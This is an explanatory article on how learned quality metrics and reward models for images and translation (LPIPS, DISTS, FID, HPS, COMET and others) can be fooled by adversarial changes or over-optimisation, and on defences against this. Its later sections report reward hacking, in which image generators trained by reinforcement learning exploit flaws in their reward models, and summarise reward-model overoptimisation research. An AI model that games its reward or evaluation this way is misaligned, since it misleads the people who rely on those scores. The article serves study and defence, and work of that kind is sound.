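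These percentages also depend on how far apart the two versions were initially. On pairs of 256 by 256 pixel images for which more than 85 per cent of people had agreed, the same kind of change reversed 4 per cent of DISTS's correct rankings and 73 per cent of LPIPS's. On large images from a compression contest, it reversed 33 per cent for DISTS and over 98 per cent for SSIM and LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu think the contest pairs were easier to reverse because they were closer in quality.

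In all these tests the change made a good image score worse, which would help someone trying to hide a copied picture but not someone trying to inflate a score. Ghildyal and Liu also tried the reverse on LPIPS by altering the version that people had unanimously rejected. In 60 per cent of the sets that LPIPS had ranked correctly, the altered version then scored as the closer one. The average change was about 1.3 grey levels. They checked by eye that the changes in their main tests were hard to see, but nobody rated the altered images again.

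### Visible damage that improves the score

The best human evidence that LPIPS and DISTS fail to penalise changes people dislike comes from Siniukov and colleagues, who trained networks to alter photographs before JPEG compression. Both metrics usually rated the altered images as better, but people mostly preferred the unaltered ones. With ordinary JPEG software at a low quality setting, the average gain was 19 per cent for LPIPS and 6 per cent for DISTS. The gain was largest for low-contrast pictures and disappeared for very high-contrast ones.

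This is a more realistic test than a search that can change every pixel of one picture. Each of these networks had to use the same few weights on every photograph, and its output then went through JPEG compression. LPIPS and DISTS still gave the damaged images better scores.

DISTS does better when the optimiser is free to reproduce the reference. In Ding and colleagues' recovery test, optimising DISTS restored the photograph, while optimising LPIPS restored most of the structure but left visible artefacts. A codec can't freely reproduce the reference, so DISTS can pass this test and still reward the wrong kind of damage in compressed images.

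### Averaging over random transformations

Kettunen and colleagues' remedy, E-LPIPS, changes both images in the same random way before comparing them, and averages the result over many such changes. It shifts, flips and shrinks the images, swaps their colour channels and varies their brightness. It also switches off a random 1 per cent of the network's values, and compares the images at every layer, including the original pixels. To fool the metric, an altered image has to keep its misleading score under all these variations.

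When the researchers repeated their blindness test with full knowledge of the defence, the images ended up 3 times as far from the original as slight noise, down from 16 times. Using all layers and smoother pooling reduced the figure to 14.5, adding shifts and flips reduced it to 10.8, colour changes to 6.3, shrinking to 4.6 and the random switching-off to 3.0. In the oversensitivity test, the largest distance fell from 3.1 to 0.63 times that between unrelated photographs, which is still large for such a faint change.

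E-LPIPS agreed with human choices 69.2 per cent of the time, a result between those of the two ordinary versions of LPIPS. Its main drawback is computing time, because a precise score needs at least 300 evaluations, each about 10 per cent slower than an ordinary LPIPS evaluation. When training a network, one random variation per step is usually enough, so E-LPIPS takes no longer than LPIPS.

Ghildyal and Liu's results for E-LPIPS are less favourable. They took images altered to reverse LPIPS's choice and scored them with other metrics. Slight warping combined with small pixel changes reversed up to 33 per cent of E-LPIPS's correct choices, compared with 43 per cent for the VGG version of LPIPS. With warping alone, the figures were 21 per cent for E-LPIPS and 6 per cent for LPIPS. Random transformations therefore reduce some weaknesses without making the metric more stable in general.

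### Training on altered images

Adversarial training adds deliberately altered images to a metric's training data so that the metric learns to score them correctly. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applies this to LPIPS. But an alteration can slightly change an image's quality, so the original rating may no longer be exactly right.

Gushchin and colleagues restrict the range of an altered image's score instead of assigning the image a new rating. In each batch of 16 training images, they leave eight unaltered as "anchors". An altered image's score must fall between the scores of two anchors, the ones rated just below and just above the image's original rating. If those anchors score 5.7 and 6.3, a score of 6.1 incurs no penalty, while a score of 7.1 is penalised for being 0.8 too high.

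They prove a limit on the largest error in a batch:

largest error ≤ ε + η + R·δ

Here ε is the largest error on the anchors, η is the largest gap in rating between an altered image and its neighbouring anchors, and R·δ is the furthest any altered image scores outside its permitted range. If these are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1 on a ten-point scale, no error can exceed 0.45. But the theorem applies only when the altered images in the batch already score almost within their ranges. It doesn't limit how far outside its range a new image, or one altered by a stronger method, could score.

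The researchers tested this on the KADID-10k collection with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings before and after one of the stronger methods, AutoAttack, which none of the metrics had met in training:

| Metric | Unaltered images | Altered images | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.239 | 46 |
| R-LPIPS | 0.858 | 0.266 | 123 |
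| LPIPS with anchors | 0.860 | 0.532 | 339 |
| BiRQA | 0.954 | 0.350 | 105 |
| BiRQA with anchors | 0.941 | 0.597 | 259 |

Ordinary adversarial training hardly helped LPIPS here, though Gushchin and colleagues retrained R-LPIPS themselves and had a stake in the result. Training with anchors helped much more and lowered BiRQA's correlation on unaltered images by only 0.013. But BiRQA's correlation of 0.597 on altered images is lower than SSIM's on any of the three collections in the earlier table, so its ranking of them is still unreliable.

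They also compared anchored training with randomly flipping images before scoring, using the LPIPS patch data. Flipping reduced undefended BiRQA's accuracy on unaltered images from 79 to 75 per cent and raised it on altered ones from 38 to 42 per cent. With anchored training, accuracy was 78 per cent on unaltered images and 58 per cent on altered ones.

All these tests use small changes and assume the old ratings still hold, so they measure oversensitivity. The metric's response to large, visible damage by an optimiser remains untested. BiRQA's design also doesn't guarantee that a perfect copy gets the highest score, so it could score some images above the reference, as VMAF does.

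### A proven limit on how fast the score can change

LipSim gives a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on the alterations included in training. Ghazanfari and colleagues built a network whose layers can never increase the distance between two inputs, a property called 1-Lipschitz. They trained it to imitate DreamSim's output and then tuned it on human choices. The property restricts how the network can be designed, and DreamSim's own three networks don't have it.

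The output vectors have length 1, so the distance is 1 − f(x)·f(y). If someone changes the image x by δ, the score changes by:

|(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(y)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

The first step holds because f(y) has length 1, and the second because the network can't increase distances. ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The score can therefore never change by more than ‖δ‖, whatever method produced the change to the image.

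In a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every value by one level out of 255 gives a ‖δ‖ of √150,528 / 255, or 1.52. The distance ranges only from 0 to 2, so the guarantee still allows an invisible change to move the score across most of the scale. The actual movement may be much smaller, but the guarantee is strong only for even fainter changes.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also derive a limit for choosing which of two images, A or B, is closer to the reference. If their distances from the reference differ by M, no change to the reference smaller than M / ‖f(A) − f(B)‖ can reverse the choice. For example, if the distances are 0.2 and 0.3 and the output vectors f(A) and f(B) are 0.5 apart, the limit is 0.2. A change of that size, spread evenly over the same picture, is about an eighth of a grey level.

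Even a much tighter bound would not exclude blindness. A metric that gives every pair of images a distance of 0 satisfies the bound perfectly, because its score never changes, yet it can't detect any damage at all. Ruling out both failures would need limits on both sides:

m·V(x, y) ≤ d(x, y) ≤ M·V(x, y)

V is the visible difference between the images, and m and M are positive constants. LipSim provides only an upper limit, and it uses pixel distance in place of V. A useful lower limit would need a reliable formula for visible difference, which is what these metrics are meant to approximate.

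In Ghildyal and Liu's main test, DISTS was the most stable metric when faint changes covered the whole picture. Yet people clearly rejected the images that Siniukov and colleagues had altered to improve their DISTS scores.

### Does SSIM's gap narrow, move or widen?

For images that nobody has optimised, learned metrics generally match perceived quality more closely than SSIM does. The improvement is largest for textures and the output of restoration software. On PIPAL, a collection of 23,200 images built for judging restoration, Gushchin and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.36 for SSIM, 0.60 for LPIPS, 0.66 for DISTS and 0.82 for BiRQA. Some of that advantage may come from training on other images in the same collection.

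Optimising for LPIPS or DISTS instead of SSIM mostly changes which errors go unpenalised, rather than eliminating them. SSIM scores smooth patches above invented texture, while LPIPS and DISTS penalise noise too lightly when it resembles texture. The newer metrics' errors can be less harmful, since viewers preferred the networks that Ding's team trained on LPIPS or DISTS for every task except removing noise.

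Faint changes to images reversed far more of LPIPS's correct rankings than SSIM's, and a search constrained only by LPIPS could turn one photograph into something close to another. Replacing SSIM with LPIPS therefore makes a score more accurate for ordinary outputs but easier to inflate for anyone who can optimise against it.

Adding a second learned metric gives only partial protection. The warped and altered images that reversed LPIPS's rankings also reversed up to 33 per cent of DISTS's correct rankings, compared with 26 per cent for SSIM and 12 per cent for plain pixel distance. On larger images with clearer differences, the figures were about 4 per cent for DISTS and SSIM, and under 1 per cent for pixel distance. This is further evidence that PSNR and SSIM can be useful checks on network-based metrics.

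## Scores for generated images that have no reference

PSNR and SSIM compare an image with the original, so they can expose one altered to improve its LPIPS score. A picture generated from the prompt "a red bicycle against a brick wall" has no original. Thousands of different pictures would be good answers, and using one photograph as the reference would penalise good pictures that differ from it.

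SSIM would be especially misleading here. As with the erased grass, a smooth grey image of roughly the right brightness scores higher on average than a good picture of another bicycle, because the new picture's wheels and bricks are in different places from those in the photograph.

Without a reference, there is also no output known to deserve the top score, so an inflated score is hard to tell from a deserved one. VMAF's error was easy to prove because a badly damaged image outscored a perfect copy of the reference. If a no-reference metric gives a generated picture 97, there is no perfect copy whose score can be compared with it.

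### How FID compares two sets of images

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) needs no single right answer, because it compares whole sets of images:

1. Run both sets, usually about 50,000 images each, through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the object classes of a collection called ImageNet. Keep the 2,048 feature values it calculates just before choosing a class.
2. For each set, calculate the mean of every feature and the covariances between features.
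3. Treat each set as a multi-dimensional bell curve and calculate the distance between the two curves.

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2·(Σr·Σg)^½)

Here μ is the mean vector, Σ is the covariance matrix, r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)². Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images. If half of a generator's images have a value of 3 and the other half have a value of 7, their mean and standard deviation match those of the real images and the distance is 0, even though no generated image has the typical value of 5.

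### Lowering FID without better images

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) found that FID for generated portraits was most sensitive to areas outside the face, where the network had detected ImageNet classes such as seat belts, bow ties and academic caps. ImageNet has no class for people or faces.

This suggested a way to lower FID without changing the generator. The researchers generated 250,000 images, gave each a weight, and used gradient descent to find the weights that minimised FID. They then sampled 50,000 of the images, using the weights as probabilities. As a check, they recalculated the distance with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which they had not used to choose the images.

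| Images | FID, random sample | FID, selected sample | Change in FID | Change in CLIP-based distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that a 60 per cent improvement would normally count as a major breakthrough and should be obvious to the eye, but they could see no clear improvement. The images with the largest and smallest weights included realistic and visibly flawed pictures in roughly equal proportions. The CLIP-based distance fell slightly, so the images may have improved a little, but most of the fall in FID came from matching the mix of ImageNet objects.

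FID can also be misleading when nobody is trying to game it. Projected FastGAN, a generator trained with the help of an ImageNet network, reached about the same FID on faces as StyleGAN2, an older system, but distorted the faces much more. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) describes another case, in which the generator with the worse faces got the better FID because its mix of predicted ImageNet classes was closer to that of the real photographs. The paper proposes comparing wavelet coefficients, which describe detail at several scales, instead of a classifier's features.

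### FID and human judges

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested how well FID agrees with people's judgements of realism across 41 generators and four image collections. More than 1,000 participants gave 207,000 responses. For each response, a participant saw one image and decided whether it was real or generated. The researchers considered a generator more realistic the more often people mistook its images for real ones.

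None of the existing metrics correlated strongly with this measure. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, fooled people most often on three of the four collections and matched the best rivals on the fourth. FID often ranked them below generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator. Differences in diversity, which the human test doesn't capture, didn't explain the disagreement when measured separately. Stein and colleagues recommend replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, because distances computed from its features agreed much better with people's judgements.

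A better network doesn't remove every problem. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) found that giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 more steps to remove noise improves individual images, as scored by ImageReward, a model of human preference, but worsens its FID against COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They split FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space and found that a single direction, running from cluttered scenes to pictures of one simple subject, accounted for two-thirds of the increase.

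FID was therefore measuring a real difference, because COCO photographs are cluttered and the generator's pictures became simpler as they became cleaner. That difference matters if the goal is to imitate COCO, but hardly matters if it is to make a good picture of a bicycle. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that FID tends to work better when the images in the reference collection resemble one another, and that the choice of collection still matters with DINOv2 features or a different distance formula.

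### Training a generator on FID

Researchers long used FID only to evaluate generators, because a training step can't process 50,000 images at once. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), Yang, Geng and colleagues solved this by keeping running averages of the feature statistics and calculating gradients only for the latest 1,024 images. They could then train a generator directly on FID, or on the same distance calculated with another network's features.

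To compare networks, they divided each distance by the distance that real photographs get:

FDr = FD(generated images, training photographs) / FD(validation photographs, training photographs)

Validation photographs are real pictures that the researchers kept out of the training set, so they score exactly 1. FDr⁶ is the average of this ratio over six networks. These are the results for one small generator:

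| Images | FID | FDr with CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generator before this training | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Trained on FID | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| Trained on SigLIP features | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| Trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on FID cut FID by three-quarters, to less than half the score of real photographs. The CLIP ratio, which none of these versions had trained on, fell by only a tenth. The pictures looked better than before, but the version with the lowest FID didn't produce the best ones. Training on SigLIP, a newer network that links images and text, produced better-formed objects but more than doubled FID.

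Real photographs partly replace the missing reference, because a set of generated images shouldn't score better than a set of real ones. Yang and colleagues also asked people to compare pictures in pairs. People preferred the trained generators to the original ones, but they still chose real photographs over the best generator, even though it had a better (lower) FID. FDr⁶ ranked the photographs above that generator, as people did. The researchers present FDr⁶ as a more robust automatic score, but say it shouldn't replace human evaluation.

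FID can improve with longer training while other measures get worse. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on the same loss and found that between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4 per cent while the held-out CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5 per cent. They also searched for a single noise pattern to add to every picture from an unchanged generator. The pattern was clearly visible, yet it improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

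The proposed remedy adds a feature network that keeps learning, during training, features on which real and generated images still differ. The generator is then trained to remove those differences. Compared with the fixed loss, this lowered FDr⁶ by 38 per cent on one generator and 32 per cent on a larger one. The method suits training better than published comparisons, because the network adapts to each generator and different teams' scores would not be comparable.

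### Scores for a single picture

FID can't be used to choose between two pictures, so developers use four kinds of score for that. People or programs trained each kind to predict something different.

No-reference quality models score how good an image looks, without using the prompt, and return a single number. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two families. Older formulas such as NIQE measure how far an image's statistics depart from those of natural photographs. Newer models are neural networks trained on rated images to predict the average rating people would give.

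Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness as Architecture* that attackers can exploit the missing reference, for instance to move up a ranking of image-enhancement methods. One known attack raises the score of any picture by adding the same faint noise. Their defence inserts a layer that can't amplify small changes. On one quality model, it reduced the average gain from an attack from 0.409 to 0.289 with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but scoring took almost three times as long. Training on attacked images removed the gain, but the rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.926 to 0.855.

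Text–image match scores check whether the picture shows what the prompt asked for. CLIP turns the picture and the text into two vectors and returns their similarity. GenEval instead runs an object detector and checks the number, colour and position of the objects it finds. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, use a graded version of its counting test as a reward:

reward = 1 − |objects found − objects requested| / objects requested

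A picture with four cars instead of five gets 0.8, even if the cars are badly drawn. The result also depends on the detector. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. *DynEval* (2026) illustrates other weaknesses, including a trained match score's trouble with counting and with prompts that specify what to leave out.

Preference reward models learn from people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP trained further on such choices, while ImageReward builds on BLIP, another image-and-text network. A common way to train on pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

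P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If image A scores one point higher than image B, about 73 per cent of people should prefer A. Adding 100 to every score would not change these predictions, so the scale has no natural maximum, and a generator trained on the score can always be pushed to score higher.

Vision–language judges are large models that take a picture and a written question as input. Some output a score, some output yes or no, and for others the score is the probability of the word "yes". In *GenOlympiad* (2026), such a judge agreed with the majority of three people on 95.3 per cent of 365 questions. On 117 questions that required finding specific evidence in the picture, agreement was 68.4 per cent when the judge answered without first locating that evidence. *GenPuzzle* (2026) concludes that a judge can support average scores over many pictures, but that people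 still need to review ambiguous ones. Both studies used pictures from ordinary generators that had not been trained on the judge's answers.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared scores of all four kinds on 202 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture had a visible flaw, such as an extra limb or a misshapen object, and the other did not.

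| Score | Kind | Sound picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | Quality | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA | Quality | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Grounding DINO | Match (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| HPS | Preference | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | Preference | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | Vision–language judge | 86 | 92 | 24 |

MANIQA performed worse than chance. The detector could usually find the requested objects in both pictures, so it gave them the same score. A generator trained on any of these scores therefore gets little or no penalty for malformed objects.

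### The over-optimisation curve

The standard account of what happens when someone keeps raising a learned score comes from research on text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided paying people to judge every answer by using a large reward model, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train other reward models, called proxies. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and recorded how the gold score changed.

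They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model's range of answers moves away from the original model's. For keeping the best of n answers, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gain R in gold score followed these formulas:

best of n: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation cancels it. The researchers fitted both numbers to the data. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fit results up to n = 60,000.

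Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best of n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, keeping the best of 100 answers gives a gain of 1.18, and reaching the peak gain of 1.25 takes about 1,400 answers. Generating more answers than that makes the chosen one worse, while its proxy score keeps rising.

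In the earlier best-of-100 example, quality kept rising because the errors were normally distributed and independent of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton make the same point, so the fall in quality they observed must have another cause, such as errors with heavier tails or answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Quality peaked higher with larger proxies and more training comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

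The gold model is also a learned model with a similar design, so the experiment couldn't detect flaws it shared with the proxies. The fall might begin earlier if people were the judges.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits language models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data don't clearly favour the logarithmic form. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a model should be allowed to move for a given number of human comparisons, since that number affects both the curve's height and the position of its peak.

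### Training image generators on a reward

Much recent work on images uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that first became popular for language models. Liu and colleagues adapted it to flow models, the type behind many current image generators, which like diffusion models start from random noise. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures and the reward model scores them. Each picture then gets an advantage:

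advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Because the advantages are divided by the spread of the scores, scores of 21, 22, 22 and 23 give the same advantages as 22.00, 22.01, 22.01 and 22.02. When the pictures are almost equally good, the training signal may consist mostly of the reward model's errors. A judge that compared pictures in pairs and could declare a tie would avoid exaggerating such small differences, although it could still choose the wrong picture.

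The method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63 to 95 per cent on GenEval, and from 59 to 92 per cent on drawing requested text correctly. Four other automatic scores, measured on a separate set of prompts, hardly changed. But when Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the pictures lost their diversity. A score that rates one picture at a time can't measure this, because each picture may look fine on its own.

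*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same training method produced the over-optimisation curve on images. The reward kept rising while a separate gold score soon began to fall steadily, and the images lost detail, variety and agreement with the prompt.

The damage depends on the reward:

| Reward | Typical result of long training |
|---|---|
| HPS | Vivid, oversaturated colours and unrealistic scenes |
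| Object detector | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects |
| GenEval | Missing or simplified backgrounds, repeated layouts |
| Text reader | Lettering so large that it dominates the picture |
| PickScore, without a penalty | Loss of diversity |

Hong and colleagues report the first two results. They found malformed objects with every reward they tried, including a human body merged with a bear's head. *GDRO* (2026) reports the oversized lettering, with the text-reading score reaching a perfect 1.0 as the images lost detail and drifted from the prompt. *DiT-Reward* (2026) tested two preference rewards, and training on either eventually produced stiff, front-facing people and objects, invented details and a narrow range of styles.

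The best human evidence is from *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), which trains a generator on features from DINO, an image network, with a reward that adapts as the generator changes. It reports a 93.5 per cent win rate in human evaluation against a generator trained on PickScore, even though PickScore was built from human choices. This shows that a much better training goal was available, but not that PickScore training made the original generator worse.

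Average scores can also improve even when images have visible artefacts. After training on HPS, the small generator that Hong and colleagues used rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for realism on the WISE benchmark, despite the oversaturated colours. This could happen if the original pictures were poor.

### Penalties for leaving the original model

A common defence subtracts a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from its original behaviour:

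goal = average reward − β·KL(new generator ‖ original generator)

If training found the exact optimum, each picture's new probability would be proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). Suppose one in 10,000 of the original generator's pictures exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores one point more than the rest. With β at 0.1, these pictures become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rest and make up 69 per cent of the new output. Raising β to 0.2 reduces that factor to about 148 and their share to 1.5 per cent.

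A strong enough penalty can therefore keep rare exploits rare. But it also holds back real improvement, because it applies the same multiplier to a better picture that has the same reward and original probability as an exploit. *iADD* (2026) reports that a KL penalty made training more robust but limited how well the generator could do.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty does more than slow training. In experiments on text, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. But Liu and colleagues found that, with a suitable penalty, an image generator eventually matched the reward of the unpenalised version while its images kept their quality and diversity.

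*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that the penalty can reduce the reward only slightly. Training on PickScore raised that score from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it. The held-out ImageReward score rose from 0.87 to 1.24 without the penalty and to 1.28 with it. With the penalty, the CLIP score fell slightly, from 27.99 to 27.81, so the pictures matched their prompts no better than before training.

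Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, disagree. They compared runs with and without the penalty at similar rewards and found similar flaws in the pictures. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long the damage takes to appear.

Both results are possible because the penalty favours the smallest change to the generator that raises the reward. If small, harmless changes can raise the reward a long way, the penalty prevents unnecessary drift, such as a loss of diversity. But if the easiest way to raise an object detector's score is to leave out the background, the penalised generator will still leave it out. The two teams also looked for different kinds of damage, and Liang and colleagues judged the damage by looking at the pictures.

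Another approach limits how much each training step can change the generator. GRPO normally does this by ignoring further gains once a picture has become much more likely. Wang and colleagues show that this limit rarely takes effect for high-scoring pictures in flow models, because the measured change in likelihood is skewed downwards. After they corrected the skew, the gold score stayed stable at a similar reward. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) replaces the limit with one based on KL divergence and reports less loss of image quality at similar accuracy on complex prompts.

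### Combining rewards and stopping early

GenEval doesn't score the background and HPS gives rich scenes higher scores, so training on both should protect the background. When Liang and colleagues added HPS to GenEval, the images kept the requested objects and regained their scenery, as expected. In a run with three rewards, the GenEval score reached 0.92, compared with 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward. Combining rewards only delayed the damage, and with enough training the model could still come to rely on the shortcuts.

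Combining scores doesn't protect against a flaw that none of them detects. Hong and colleagues trained on HPS together with an object detector and still got malformed objects, as expected from how both scored the flawed pictures. They then built a reward for this one problem, equal to the probability that a vision–language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 example pictures.

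Adding this reward to HPS raised realism on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The new reward is also a learned score, so a generator could eventually exploit it too.

Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping training early as a safeguard. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the reward keeps rising, and Wang and colleagues note that stopping too soon gives up real improvement. A developer therefore needs a second signal that training doesn't use. *GDRO* uses UnifiedReward, which fell as the lettering grew, and combines it with the text-reading score into a corrected score.

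Simpler measurements can also provide a warning. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracks average brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness during training on ImageReward. None of these measures quality, but a steady rise in saturation is a reason to inspect the images before training further.

Restricting what the optimiser can change may prevent more damage than monitoring for damage. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) optimises the random noise each picture starts from instead of retraining the generator on the reward. After 800 training steps on an aesthetic reward, the pictures kept 99.2 per cent of their original diversity, measured by LPIPS, and scored higher on two no-reference quality models. Training only the encoder of a learned codec likewise did less harm than training the decoder. However,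 the evidence for better quality comes from learned scores, so people would have to compare the pictures to confirm the improvement.

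## Learned scores for translation, written answers and rendered code

Developers also use automatic scores to judge and train systems that write text or program code. They can usually compare a translation with at least one human translation. If code draws a chart or a web page, they can run it and compare the result with a target image. Most written answers have no reference to compare against.

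### How BLEU and COMET score a translation

BLEU, from 2002, measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in a human reference translation:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the translation's single words that occur in the reference, and p₂ to p₄ are the same for phrases of two to four words. BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. BLEU normally covers a whole set of sentences, but one sentence is enough to show a weakness. Suppose the reference is "Green left the band in 1970":

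| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green left the band in 1980 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.76 |
| Green quit the band in 1970 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0.54 |

The correct translation scores lower because its changed word is near the middle of the sentence, where it breaks up more phrases. BLEU doesn't measure whether a change affects the meaning.

COMET, a learned metric from 2020, can treat "quit" and "left" as near-synonyms here. A multilingual network turns the source sentence, the translation and the reference into vectors, and a further layer fitted to human ratings predicts a score from them. Learned metrics like COMET agree with human ratings better than BLEU does, but it is harder to tell which errors they penalise too lightly.

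### Choosing a translation by its score

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for such errors by letting COMET choose translations. Minimum Bayes risk decoding starts with many candidate translations of the same sentence, which the translation model produces by random sampling. There is no human reference at this stage, so each candidate serves as a stand-in reference for the others. The method picks the candidate with the highest average score:

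choice = the h in C that maximises (1/|C|) · Σ u(x, h, h′)

C is the set of candidates, x is the source sentence, u is the metric, and the sum runs over every h′ in C.

A candidate with a wrong number can win even when most candidates have the right one, if the metric subtracts little for the difference. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates have the right year, and COMET subtracts only 0.01 when the years in two candidates differ. A candidate with the wrong year then loses about 0.01 on average. If its wording gains 0.02 in each comparison, it still wins.

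Amrhein and Sennrich drew 100 candidate translations for each of about 2,000 news sentences, translating between German and English, and used different metrics to choose among them. In a sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970, the translation chosen with COMET gave the year as 1980. After checking the mismatched numbers by hand, they found that 4.4 per cent of all numbers were wrong in translations chosen with BLEU, compared with 7.2 per cent with one version of COMET and 16.6 per cent with another. Names of people also matched the reference less often with COMET than with chrF++, a metric that counts shared words and character sequences.

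Part of this gap could come from using candidates as references, which COMET wasn't trained to do. With two human translations as references, the gap shrank, but COMET still did worse than the simpler metrics.

An earlier test did not reveal the problem. It compared a correct translation with a copy with swapped numbers, and COMET usually gave the correct one the higher score. COMET can therefore detect a wrong number when nothing else differs, but its penalty is too small when the candidates also differ in wording.

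Retraining COMET on artificial errors only partly helped. For translations into English, the match between numbers in the source and the translation rose from 90.3 to 92.7 out of 100, compared with 93.2 for human references. For translations into German, it rose from 89.1 to 90.2, compared with 93.5 for human references.

Selecting translations with a learned metric can improve them overall while making particular errors more common. Amrhein and Sennrich cite a study in which people preferred translations selected with BLEURT, another learned metric, to those from beam search, the usual method, which looks for the most probable translation. In their own tests, though, beam search matched numbers better than any metric-based selection.

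### When the selecting metric also judges

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, use the term metric interference for using the same or a related metric both to build a system and to evaluate it. They translated from English into Chinese with one model, drew 20 candidates per sentence, and let different metrics choose. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, served as the baseline:

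| Chosen by | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy) | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

COMET and BLEURT scores were each highest for translations selected using that same metric. Between ordinary systems, a lead of more than one COMET point would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90 per cent of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider this an overestimate here. The fall in BLEU doesn't show whether the translations got worse, because BLEU also penalises good translations that use different words from the reference. Scores on MetricX, another learned metric, improved, but MetricX may share some of COMET's weaknesses.

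The scores of individual translations provide clearer evidence. Among translations whose chrF score had not changed, those selected using COMET still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. The two scores moved in the same direction for about 63 per cent of sentences, so a minority of sentences caused most of the disagreement between the averages.

A comparison of COMET with human ratings from a 2024 translation contest showed the same distortion. A system that had used COMET to choose its translations scored higher on COMET than expected from its human ratings, which fits the definition of gaming.

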